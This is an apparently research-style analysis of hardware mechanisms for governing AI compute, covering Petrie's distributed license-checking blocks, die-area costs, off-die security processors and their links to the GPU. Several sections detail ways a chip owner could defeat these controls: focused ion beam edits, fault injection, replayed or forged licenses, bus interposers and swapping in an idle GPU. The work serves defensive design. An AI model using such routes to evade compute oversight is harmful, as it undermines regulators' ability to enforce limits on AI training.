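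Another variant uses shared secret keys instead of public-key cryptography, which future quantum computers may be able to break. The factory writes a different 256-bit key into each block, and the authorizer uses a copy of that key to make licenses. An attacker who extracts one key can open only one block. However, the authorizer has to protect a copy of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes.

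The last variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each nonce selects 50 of them. The license must contain the values of those 50 bits. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits requested and have to guess the rest, which would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

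That estimate looks too generous. If the block asks for different bits after each wrong guess, the attacker has a 3/4 chance of getting any one bit right, by knowing it half the time and guessing correctly half the rest. The chance for all 50 is

(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷,

so the average is 1.8 million guesses, or about 20 days. The repair is cheap: with 20,000 stored bits and 100 bits per license, the same calculation gives about 100,000 years.

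A chip could carry several of these designs at once, so that breaking one of them would leave the others working.

### The redundancy argument in numbers

Suppose bypassing a block takes one physical edit, each edit succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the chip. The chance of bypassing *k* blocks is then *p*ᵏ.

| Success rate per edit | All of 1,000 edits succeed | All of 10,000 edits succeed |
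|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00004 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 99.99% | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With 1,000 blocks, an attacker whose edits each succeed 99% of the time gets one working chip from about 23,000. At 99.9%, the attacker gets one from fewer than three. The protection therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in the success rate of each edit. The rates in the table are only illustrations, because Petrie gives no figure for a single edit.

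He does give reasons to expect a low one. The features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve, and a designer can put the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that an edit risks damaging both. On the other hand, *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) describes circuit editing as an established use of these tools in debugging new chips.

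The formula also assumes that the attacker needs to disable every block. Petrie writes that an attacker must get round "every single security block", but elsewhere that they must disable "the majority". Suppose that 1,000 blocks are spread evenly over 100 computing units and a failed edit ruins only the unit it is in. If each edit has a 99% chance of success, all ten edits in a unit succeed with probability 0.90, so the attacker frees about 90 of the 100 units. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty units switched off, so such a chip might still be useful. Placing blocks on paths that all the units share, such as the switches that carry data between them, would prevent this. Petrie suggests both switches and addition circuits as possible locations, and switches seem much the better choice.

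### Failures that affect every block

Blocks with the same design can also have the same flaw. If the probability of a flaw that opens all of them is *q*, the attacker's chance of success becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ.

With *q* at 1% and *p*ᵏ at 0.00004, the total is 0.01004, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding more blocks cannot bring the total below 1%. Like the shared bug in Rohlf's comparison, the flaw would also open every chip of that model. This is the best argument for mixing several block designs, although mixing helps only where the designs really differ.

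The blocks also share power and clock signals, so a disturbance in either reaches all of them at once. Identical blocks at the same stage of a check might then fail together. Petrie proposes randomizing the timing of the checks to prevent this.

Even if the blocks fail independently, *p*ᵏ is the wrong formula for fault injection, because a failed attempt may do no damage and leave the attacker free to try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling a given block, and a fooled block keeps its allowance while the attacker retries the others, the attacker would get through all 1,000 blocks after about 745 rounds on average. Petrie's proposed glitch detectors would stop this accumulation by resetting a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance, so reliable detectors matter more against this kind of attack than the number of blocks.

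If the chip has a computation path that no security block controls, an attacker can bypass the blocks by rewriting the workload to use only that path. The attack needs no laboratory, and the same software would work on every chip of that model. Petrie calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control each path.

A stolen authorization key would defeat the whole system even if every block worked as intended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies license forgery as a major enforcement risk. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, storing it in certified security hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

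The number of licenses makes such care difficult. Petrie assumes two licenses a day for each block, so 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips would require 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. A key in constant automated use is harder to guard than one that officials rarely use. If the signing key were stolen, chips already in use would keep accepting forged licenses even after the authorizer discovered the theft, because the public key is part of the silicon.

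### A critique and the nearest working hardware

The main published critique is in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which compares the blocks with a single guarantee processor in an enclosure. Ansari sees the blocks' redundancy as their strength, but considers them weak because they are exposed across the chip without a single tamper-proof boundary. The enclosed processor is easier to harden but is a single point of failure. "Exposed" seems too strong for circuits inside a sealed package, but nothing in the basic design reacts when someone opens that package. Ansari classes on-chip metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype.

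*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a related design, built on a programmable chip, that puts a single gate between a processor and an accelerator. Normally the processor starts a job by writing 12 settings to the accelerator, one at a time. With the gate in place, a separate authority encrypts and authenticates the complete list and adds a sequence number. The gate passes nothing on until it has checked everything. In El-Hadedy's tests, the gate let through every approved job (21,000 in total) and stopped all 14,700 attempts to run a tampered or replayed one. Checking delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. An automated solver proved 33 properties of the release circuit in about 15 seconds, which is encouraging for efforts to verify small security blocks.

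These tests don't show that Petrie's blocks would resist attacks by the chip's owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and fault injection, and assumes that the attacker does not control the gate's key, clock or reset. An owner with the chip on a laboratory bench controls at least the clock and reset. A reset is less of a threat to Petrie's block, because it only returns the block's allowance to zero.

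Petrie's design could be extended so that licenses allow only certain models or workloads, but one of El-Hadedy's results suggests a risk in approving a workload piece by piece. In a software model, El-Hadedy checked each setting separately and combined parts of two approved jobs. The accelerator started a job that nobody had approved in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. Checking the complete job stopped all the unapproved jobs. Thousands of blocks that each approve their own part of a workload could have the same weakness, so detailed rules might bring back a central check and its single point of failure.

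### Same-die checks in place of an enclosure

Members of the online forum LessWrong had debated the idea before Petrie's paper appeared. In *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*, Cale suggested that putting a verifier on the GPU die might be an alternative to anti-tamper enclosures. If the verifier is a separate chip, the enclosure has to stop an attacker from separating it from the GPU. If they share a die, the attacker has to change the logic without breaking the chip, which Cale had heard might be hard even for a state.

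Another member, robo, had already described "toll units" much like Petrie's blocks, each with a random number generator, a public key and a counter. robo wanted them on the die mainly to prevent replay. A separate chip must send the GPU a message permitting it to run, and an attacker can record that message and send it again unless the GPU can detect old messages. So even a design with a separate processor seems to need some checking logic on the die. Cale doubted that many units were necessary and preferred signed code, which the manufacturer could update with new rules more easily than fixed circuits.

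Vladimir_Nesov agreed that checks spread widely over the die probably could not be circumvented. He expected it to be infeasible to modify more than 10,000 chips, but said he was reasoning from general principle, not specific knowledge.

The strongest objections came from jonathan h of TamperSec, which makes secure enclosures for AI hardware and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In his replies to Cale, he estimated that a focused ion beam machine rents for $100 to $350 an hour, one modification takes less than an hour, and the total cost is likely below $1,000. He added that an attacker could reach the transistors from the back of the die, avoiding the metal layers that Nesov was counting on. His evidence was thin, because the paper he cited for preparation time was about reading memory in a small microcontroller, not modifying a GPU, and his figure for the H100's smallest features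 came from an AI chatbot.

His prices are also for a single modification. If each took an hour, 1,000 of them would occupy a machine for about six weeks and cost $100,000 to $350,000 for one chip, not counting failures. The objection is therefore much more serious for a single on-die module than for Petrie's thousands of blocks. jonathan h also considered editing the H100's logic the most advanced invasive attack he could think of, and gave reading out an authentication key as an easier one. Petrie's main design has no such key to read, but he still includes secure enclosures among his countermeasures to physical tampering.

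## How much die area governance logic takes

Governance logic on the GPU die takes space that could hold more computing circuits, as Rohlf objected. How much space it takes depends on what the module does. A license check needs several thousand logic gates. Encrypting all traffic between the GPU and its memory could take more than a tenth of the chip, by one rough estimate.

Most published estimates of the die area governance logic takes use Nvidia's H100 for comparison, which has 80 billion transistors on a die of about 814 square millimeters (mm²). Engineers often measure a circuit's size in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a simple two-input gate, which has about four transistors.

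### Ten thousand license checkers

Almost all of a security block in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is the circuit that checks signatures. The random number generator can be as small as 70 transistors. Petrie takes 9,000 gates for the signature circuit, converts them at four transistors each and rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks, the share of an H100 is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5%.

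Calculating by area gives a similar answer. On a 5-nanometer process, close to the H100's, a gate takes up roughly 0.03 square micrometers (µm²). Ten thousand blocks of 9,000 gates would cover 2.7 mm², or 0.33% of the die. Wires need room too, so if gates fill only 70% of the space set aside for them, the share rises to 0.47%.

The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, by Wenger and Hutter, which describes a processor of 8,958 gate equivalents that works on a 163-bit curve. Breaking a key of that size takes about 2⁸¹ steps, which is a thin security margin for a key that unlocks every chip. The 256-bit curves in common use today take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break.

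Larger keys need larger circuits. Published designs for 192-bit prime-field curves use about 12,000 to 23,000 gates. If the gate count grows in proportion to key length, a 256-bit version would need 16,000 to 31,000, and 10,000 blocks would take up 0.8% to 1.5% of an H100. Petrie's figure of less than 1% is therefore possible with 256-bit keys, but not certain. With 1,000 blocks, the share would be well below 1%.

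Each block can run slowly because it checks only a couple of licenses a day. The Wenger and Hutter processor needs 285,000 clock cycles for one multiplication on the curve, and a signature check takes about two of these multiplications. At 100 kilohertz, extremely slow for a modern chip, the check would finish in under six seconds. Even on an old 0.13-micrometer process, the processor's reported power draw at that speed is 3.2 microwatts, so 10,000 of them would together draw 32 milliwatts.

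Protection against quantum computers is much harder to fit into every block. One recent open-source engine for ML-DSA, a standardized quantum-resistant signature scheme, takes up 0.114 mm² on a 5-nanometer process. Ten thousand copies would cover 1,140 mm², more than the whole H100 die. That engine also generates keys, signs messages and resists side-channel attacks, which a license checker doesn't need to do. But even if a stripped-down version were a tenth of the size, 10,000 copies would cover 14% of the die.

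### An AES core that is too small

As an alternative for quantum resistance, Petrie proposes shared-key blocks that use AES, a standard cipher. He writes that an AES core with side-channel protection occupies 20 µm² on a 40-nanometer process, and concludes that tens of thousands of these cores would fit in less than 1% of a modern accelerator's area.

The 20 µm² is almost certainly a mistake. A single gate takes up roughly 0.7 µm² on a 40-nanometer process, so the core would have fewer than 30 gates. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built what was then the smallest reported AES circuit, and it needed 2,400 gates. Even on a 5-nanometer process, that circuit would take up about 72 µm², and it lacks full side-channel protection.

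Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018). In the abstract, they report that their design is at least 55.08% smaller than the best comparable earlier design, but they give no area in square micrometers. A lost factor of a thousand might explain the error, since 20,000 µm² at 40 nanometers would hold about 28,000 gates, a plausible size for a protected core.

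The mistake matters because protected AES cores vary so much in size:

| AES core | Gates per core | 10,000 cores as a share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact research design with basic side-channel protection | 6,000 | 0.3% |
| Petrie's figure, if it should be 20,000 µm² | 28,000 | 1.4% |
| AES unit in the OpenTitan security chip | 113,000 | 5.7% |

Only the smallest of these supports Petrie's conclusion. At that size, about 33,000 cores would fit in 1% of the chip. The OpenTitan unit is a general-purpose component with features a license checker could leave out, so 5.7% is a high estimate. A designer could also include AES in only some of the blocks.

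### Measured roots of trust

A single module can contain much more logic than each of many copies could. Two open-source roots of trust have published sizes, and both contain most of what a module would need to check licenses and sign reports.

According to CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that publishes the Caliptra design, Caliptra takes up 0.49 mm² on an unnamed advanced process as of April 2025, or about 0.06% of an H100-sized die. Working memory accounts for about 65% of that area. The figure excludes read-only memory. It also leaves out some of the space needed for wiring, because it comes from synthesis, the step that turns a design into a list of gates.

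The figure is consistent with an earlier one from an engineer on the project, who told SemiAnalysis for its article *Caliptra* that the first version took up well under 1 mm² on a 7-nanometer process.

OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a complete security chip that can sit on a circuit board. *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (OpenTitan, 2024) puts it at 4.34 million gate equivalents, including its memories. At four transistors per gate equivalent, this is about 17 million transistors, or 0.02% of the number in an H100. The ring of pads that connects the chip to a board makes up nearly 13% of the total, and an on-die module would not need it. The synthesis report estimates Earl Grey's power use at 77 milliwatts, whereas Petrie and Aarne give up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200.

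Quantum resistance also takes little die area in a single module. The ML-DSA engine, though far too large to copy 10,000 times, would occupy only 0.014% of an H100's die if included once. In *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, lowRISC, which hosts OpenTitan, expects to add quantum-resistant cryptography without making the chip much larger, partly by moving to a newer manufacturing process.

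Giving the module its own processor core also takes a reasonable amount of die area. In *Protecting enclaves from side-channel attacks through physical isolation*, Van der Maas (2023) evaluated Praesidio's separate secure cores in simulation and on a programmable chip, and judged the extra area acceptable for a general-purpose processor, which is much smaller than a GPU.

Ten thousand of Petrie's original blocks contain 90 million gates, about as many as 21 complete OpenTitan chips. Spreading the check over the die therefore takes far more area than centralizing it, although both amounts are small.

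### Rechecking the GPU's work

Some rules require the module to check what the GPU computed, not just how much. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the GPU's owner could declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the module could recompute a random part of the result. They would like the module to be powerful enough to double-check one streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the computing unit repeated across the GPU. They put this at 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, or 0.52%.

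The count of 192 appears to come from the wrong Blackwell chip. It matches GB202, the largest die in Nvidia's gaming and workstation line. Data-center B200s are generally reported to have 148 active units, spread over two dies, so one unit is 0.68% of the computing power. On an H100, which has 132 active units, one unit is 0.76%.

These are shares of computing power. The share of die area should be a little smaller, because a GPU die also holds caches, memory controllers and connections to other chips. But a module that recomputes results needs the same inputs as the unit it checks. On an H100, 1/132 of the memory traffic is about 23 gigabytes a second, so the module needs a fast path to memory as well as arithmetic circuits.

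The module doesn't have to be this large. Suppose that it rechecks randomly chosen operations and the owner has falsified 1,000 of them. If it can recheck one operation in 192, the chance that it misses every false one is

(1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

With a tenth of the computing power, the module would have a 59% chance of missing all of 1,000 false operations, but only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of 10,000. A designer can therefore save die area by accepting slower detection of persistent cheating. This works for a training run that lasts months, but not for a rule that must stop a violation before it finishes.

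### Encrypting the traffic

Encryption could take more area than any of these functions, because the circuits must keep up with the links they protect. Petrie and Aarne estimate how many operations are needed for AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and lets the receiver detect changes. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Detecting changes adds about half as many, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

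They then compare this with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. For NVLink, the calculation is

(900 × 10⁹) × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%.

The same method gives 11.4% for traffic to and from HBM. For PCIe, their report gives about 0.5%, which is correct, but the formula beside it misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 gigabytes a second, the HBM figure. The correct PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second gives 0.48%.

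Petrie and Aarne treat the percentages as shares of computing power, energy or board space, and call them only order-of-magnitude estimates. They are probably much too high as estimates of die area, because a GPU's arithmetic circuits have to handle many kinds of calculation and move data in and out of registers at every step, while an AES engine has its fixed steps wired one after another.

The percentages could be too low, however, if the GPU had to encrypt the data with its existing units. Nearly all of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations come from units that multiply matrices. AES replaces bytes using a fixed table and combines bits. The matrix units can't do either, so the GPU would have to use its slower general-purpose circuits.

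We can roughly estimate what dedicated engines need by assuming that each one takes in a 16-byte block every clock cycle at one gigahertz, and so handles 16 gigabytes a second. We also assume that each engine has 500,000 gates, more than four times as many as OpenTitan's whole AES unit. The assumed figures were not measured on a real engine.

| Link | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of an H100's operations | Dedicated engines needed | Their share of an H100's transistors |
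|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 0.48% | 8 | 0.02% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% | 57 | 0.14% |
| HBM | 3,000 | 11.4% | 188 | 0.47% |

Even if side-channel protection tripled the size of each engine, HBM encryption would take up only 1.4% of the chip. The engines would also use power whenever data moved, unlike a license checker, which is idle almost all day.

In AES-GCM, the engine can prepare its stream of secret bits before the data arrives, so encrypting the data takes only one simple combining step. Petrie and Aarne expect this step to add almost no delay. The H100's existing PCIe encryption does add a delay, but they attribute it to Nvidia's particular implementation.

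Some of this area is already on the chip for other purposes. The H100 encrypts PCIe traffic for confidential computing, and according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia has suggested that Blackwell GPUs may be able to encrypt NVLink traffic too. A governance module could reuse these encryption engines if it controlled their keys. If the rules require only proof that data came from an approved chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking a random sample of the traffic, at a small fraction of the overhead.

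### From area to lost compute

If governance logic reduces a GPU's computing power by the same percentage as the die area it takes up, then using 0.5% of each die in a data center with 100,000 GPUs would remove the computing power of 500 GPUs.

| Function | Share of each chip | Equivalent loss from 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One Caliptra-sized root of trust | 0.06% | 60 |
| 10,000 license checkers, 163-bit curve | 0.5% | 500 |
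| 10,000 license checkers, 256-bit curve | 0.8–1.5% | 800–1,500 |
| Rechecking one H100 computing unit | 0.76% | 760 |
| NVLink encryption, dedicated engines | 0.14% | 140 |
| HBM encryption, dedicated engines | 0.47% | 470 |
| HBM encryption, Petrie and Aarne's method | 11.4% | 11,400 |

Converting die area directly into lost computing capacity overstates the loss. Designers add or remove whole computing units, and the H100's die has 144 of them, so 0.5% of the area is less than one unit. Governance logic could also fit in a gap between larger components, or take the place of a little cache rather than a computing unit.

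Nvidia switches off 12 of the 144 units on the main version of the H100, so that it can still sell dies with manufacturing defects in a few of them. If governance logic displaced one unit, Nvidia could keep selling chips with 132 active units and have 11 spares instead of 12. Customers would lose no computing power, but slightly more dies would have too many faults to sell.

Much AI work is also limited by memory rather than arithmetic. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations in the time it takes to move 3 × 10¹² bytes to or from HBM, or 660 operations per byte. A task that needs fewer operations per byte leaves some computing units idle. For example, when an eight-bit language model generates text for 100 users at once, it performs about 200 operations per byte of weights. Removing 0.5% of the computing units would not slow this task.

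Governance logic has several possible drawbacks besides the die area it takes, and any of them could matter more. If the signals that pass through a security block arrive late, the surrounding circuits may have to run at a lower clock speed. Across 100,000 GPUs, a 1% slower clock would reduce compute-limited work by the equivalent of 1,000 GPUs, twice the loss from the area of 10,000 original license checkers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends placing blocks where signals have time to spare, but acknowledges that adding thousands of them could complicate the chip's physical design. If encryption reduced memory bandwidth, it would slow the same tasks that can spare computing units.

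Designers must also make sure that their tools do not remove security logic. Caliptra repeats some circuits so that a fault in one copy does not defeat a check, but ordinary design tools remove repeated circuits to save space. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells chipmakers to mark these parts as protected, then compare the finished list of gates with the original design. This work takes up no die area, but a mistake could leave the chip without a security check that its documentation describes.

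### Displacing compute or enlarging the die

Governance logic has to displace other circuits only if the die is already at its maximum size. The machines that print advanced chips expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 mm²), so a die that fills this area cannot grow. A designer with a smaller die can enlarge it and keep all the computing units, but the larger die costs more to manufacture.

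A larger die costs more for two reasons. Fewer fit on each silicon wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. The simplest formula for yield, the fraction of dies without a defect, is

*Y* = exp(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area.

Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a 400 mm² (4 cm²) die has a yield of exp(−0.4), or 67.0%. Adding 0.5% for governance logic increases the area to 4.02 cm² and lowers the yield to 66.9%. The number of good dies per wafer is roughly proportional to yield divided by area, so it falls by 0.7%, and each good die costs about 0.7% more. The price of the whole GPU rises by a smaller percentage because it also covers memory, packaging and other parts.

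The H100 is close to the maximum die size but has about 44 mm² to spare. Ten thousand of Petrie's original blocks would need around 4 mm², so in principle Nvidia could have added them without removing any compute. Adding them would raise the cost of each working die by about 0.9%, assuming the same defect rate.

The formula assumes that any defect ruins the die, which is too pessimistic for a GPU with spare units but may be accurate for the security blocks. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 0.4% of chips would have a defect in those 4 mm². If the blocks are inside individual computing units, the manufacturer can switch off the unit with the faulty block. But if they control the shared switches, which are the more secure location, a single faulty block could make the chip unusable. Spare switches would reduce this loss, but each would need its own security blocks.

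### Where area is a serious objection

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI developers would accept 1% to 2% in extra costs in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. A root of trust would add far less than 1%. Ten thousand license checkers and a processor that rechecks one computing unit are within the 1% to 2% range. Rohlf's objection is correct in principle, but these functions add too little to decide where the module should go. HBM encryption is the doubtful case, since it exceeds 5% by Petrie and Aarne's method but probably would not with dedicated engines.

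Area is a much stronger objection to functions that store large amounts of data. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count all the operations that contributed to a model, in which each module keeps a running record for every accelerator in the cluster. For a million sources, the record takes up about 30 megabytes. Fast on-die memory uses six transistors for each bit, so storing the record there would take

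30 × 10⁶ × 8 × 6 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹ transistors,

or 1.8% of an H100. This is more than three times as much as Petrie's original 10,000 license checkers. The module could instead keep the record in HBM and store only a short fingerprint on the die to detect changes, but it would then have to check the record each time it read it.

Delaying data is even harder. To stop an owner from splitting one large training run into several seemingly unrelated ones, Petrie and Aarne consider holding all data from outside the cluster for a few seconds. At the full PCIe rate, one second of data is 128 gigabytes. On-die memory of that size would need about 6 trillion transistors, the total in 77 H100s. The buffer would therefore have to use ordinary memory chips outside the die, and the module would have to protect the data stored there.

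## A separate security processor and its connection to the GPU

A governance module outside the main die takes no area from the GPU's compute units and can have its own memory and manufacturer. But it depends on a connection to the GPU that the owner may be able to tamper with.

### Five places outside the main die

| Place | Data it can read | How it can block the GPU | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
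| Chiplet in the GPU package | Any signals that designers route through it | Withhold data or permission | Fixed once the package is assembled |
| Logic in an HBM stack | Data in that stack | Refuse reads and writes | Fixed once the package is assembled |
| Network card | Traffic to other servers, and possibly HBM | Withhold network traffic | Replaceable, but performance depends on it |
| Plug-in management module | Power use and other board readings, and possibly HBM | Use the board's power controls | Easy |
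| Passive power monitor | Power draw | Cannot block | Very easy |

A chiplet is the closest substitute for an on-die module. If all data entering the accelerator passes through the chiplet, the chiplet can stop the GPU by blocking it. Petrie and Aarne point out that space near the main die and HBM is scarce, because the layout there affects how quickly the GPU can reach its memory.

HBM currently has little or no programmable computing power, but Petrie and Aarne report that major manufacturers such as Samsung are trying to add it so that some calculations can run next to the data. A module in the HBM could read the model's weights, take snapshots for auditors and recompute a sample of the GPU's results. The same design could also work on different accelerators, since all the leading ones use HBM. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists HBM-based chiplets that monitor memory traffic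 among the proposed ways to verify compliance.

However, each stack holds only part of the data. An H100 has five active stacks, so a module in one of them would handle about 600 of the GPU's 3,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An owner could store revealing data in the other four, so every stack would need a module.

The network card, or network interface controller (NIC), is farther from the GPU but still carries data that large workloads need. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes a second and already has programmable processors and encryption circuits. It can also read HBM through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device fetch data without the CPU copying it. Amazon fits its own network cards in NVL72 racks, so replacing this part is practical. But large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around their cards, and Petrie and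 Aarne expect switching to a governance version to be costly.

The plug-in management module follows the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard and holds the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). Operators can change the module with little effect on the AI work because the GPU can keep calculating without it. A governance processor could also use a spare drive slot, since each NVL72 tray has eight drive slots. A processor in either place might be able to read HBM over PCIe, but Nvidia's current confidential computing blocks third-party devices from doing so, and Nvidia might have to change that feature.

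A power monitor provides the least information about the GPU's work, but it can still be used to check other readings, as the existing flexHEG prototype does with high-resolution measurements. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so using the whole 10²²-operation license at full speed and full power would take about 980 kilowatt-hours. If a GPU used that much energy but reported a tenth of the operations, an auditor would want an explanation, though the discrepancy could be innocent because workloads differ in energy use per operation. An owner could also try to bypass the monitor by supplying power through another cable.

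### What separation makes easier

A Caliptra-sized root of trust would take up about 0.06% of an H100, so moving it to the board saves little die area unless the module needs large buffers or logs.

A better reason for a separate security processor is that manufacturers can make it on an older process that supports flash memory, which leading-edge GPU dies generally lack. The module could then save its license count internally instead of on an exposed memory chip. Saving the count every hour for five years takes about 44,000 writes. Spreading them over ten sections of flash would put about 4,400 writes on each, which is within the usual lifetime of such memory.

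A separate processor also avoids the leaks that come from sharing a core or cache with the owner's programs, though its power use, radio emissions and response times can still reveal information.

Inspection should be easier too, because inspectors can compare randomly selected modules with a published design without examining the GPU. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree, but they warn that extra processors might make sabotage easier, because one compromised processor could interfere with the GPU.

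### False readings, cut wires and borrowed GPUs

Suppose a processor on the board enforces the 10²²-operation license using a count from the GPU. If the owner can reduce the count to a tenth of its true value between the GPU and the processor, the license lasts 580 days instead of 58, even though the processor itself works correctly.

Reading HBM over PCIe may not solve this. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake these reads because they pass through several components.

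The owner could also disconnect the processor. As with an on-die module, the GPU should therefore run only while it keeps receiving permission, and it must recognize replayed messages, as robo pointed out.

A third trick is to connect the processor to the wrong GPU. The processor then monitors an idle chip while the GPU it should be monitoring runs without restriction. Its readings of the idle chip are accurate, and its signed report is genuine. If the processor cannot identify individual GPUs, the owner might connect several processors to the same idle GPU.

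### Exposed security chips in PCs

PCs provide the longest record of attacks on this kind of connection. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores keys and a record of the software loaded at startup. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard with a slow connection to the rest of the computer.

In 2019, Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security attached inexpensive equipment to this connection on two computers and, without opening the TPM, read the key that Windows uses to decrypt the disk. The TPM had sent the key to the computer unencrypted, as it was supposed to during startup. In 2024, a researcher known as stacksmashing did the same to an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, using a circuit board that costs less than $10.

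A governance module that only checks licenses has no such secret to send. *TPM Genie*, by Jeremy Boone of NCC Group (2018), describes a more comparable attack. Boone placed a device on the connection and changed the startup measurements before they reached the TPM. The TPM could then sign a false record with its genuine key, and a governance module might sign a false operation count in the same way.

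The TPM standard includes encrypted sessions, which would have protected the disk keys if the computer had used them. In November 2020, Microsoft also announced Pluton, a security processor that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm agreed to build into their main processors. Microsoft gave the exposed connection between a separate security chip and the main processor as one reason for the change.

Moving the security processor onto the main die stops attackers from reading its connection to the main chip, but it doesn't stop attacks through the power supply. In *faulTPM* (2023), researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults to extract the secrets of TPMs that ran inside AMD processors, with two to three hours of physical access. This takes more skill and time than reading a discrete TPM's connection.

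### Interposers on encrypted memory

In 2025, researchers attacked a faster and better-protected connection, the one between a server's CPU and its memory. They used interposers, small circuits inserted between two components to observe or change the signals. Intel and AMD encrypt the data on this connection for their trusted execution environments, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same form, so an observer can recognize when it repeats.

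According to Intel, the WireTap attack passively collected encrypted data and matched it to likely contents, while the Battering RAM attack redirected memory requests and could read and write protected memory. Both attacks could reach Intel's attestation keys. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the attack's interposer costs less than 50 euros.

Those attacks on Intel's chips used servers with older DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the passive method to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from parts available secondhand. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with fully trusted, up-to-date status, then used it to sign false reports. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

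Their most relevant test here was on Nvidia's confidential computing. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran workloads without the protection stated in the attestation report. This is the wrong-GPU trick in practice, since the genuine GPU's signature did not prove that the GPU was in the computer doing the work.

The vendors do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel calls them out of scope and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends an integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), published after the DDR5 results. AMD also rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), as it did a month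 earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a reply to a group that included the Battering RAM researchers. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, Nvidia learned of the DDR5 attack in June 2025, acknowledged it and was reportedly preparing a statement.

This position makes some sense for a cloud service, where the operator guards the building. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now accept only servers in verified locations or CPUs from an approved list. A regulator, however, cannot rely on a location that the suspected cheater controls, unless someone else also guards or inspects it.

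The attacks also limit how much a board module can safely store outside its own chip. If it kept the large traffic buffer described earlier in ordinary memory, an interposer could observe or redirect the data. To use that memory safely, the module would need encryption that hides repeated values and a way to detect both changed data and old data that the owner had restored.

### Remedies that need logic on the GPU die

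The usual defense is mutual authentication, in which each component proves its identity to the other. For a GPU and a board processor, it could work as follows:

1. The board processor sends a random number to the GPU, which signs it with a private key stored on the die.
2. The board processor checks the signature against the public key of the GPU it should be monitoring.
3. The GPU sends back a random number of its own, and the board processor signs it.
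4. The GPU checks this signature against the public key of its assigned processor.
5. The two agree on a temporary key. They use it to encrypt later messages and to add an authentication code and a sequence number to each one.

The signatures from the GPU and the processor make it possible to detect a swapped GPU or a fake processor. Authentication codes reveal altered readings, and sequence numbers prevent the owner from replaying old messages. Encryption hides the messages' contents. Its overhead is negligible for occasional counts and licenses but rises with the amount of traffic.

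None of these measures stops the owner from cutting the connection, so the GPU has to stop itself when valid messages no longer arrive. To do that, it needs a circuit that can block its work, a private key, and the logic to check the processor's messages. A board processor can therefore enforce rules securely only if the GPU die also contains a small governance module.

This on-die part can be very small. The 9,000-gate signature circuit described earlier has about 36,000 transistors, less than a millionth of the number in an H100. A complete design needs more than that circuit, but the board processor could handle the complicated rules and keep the long-term records.

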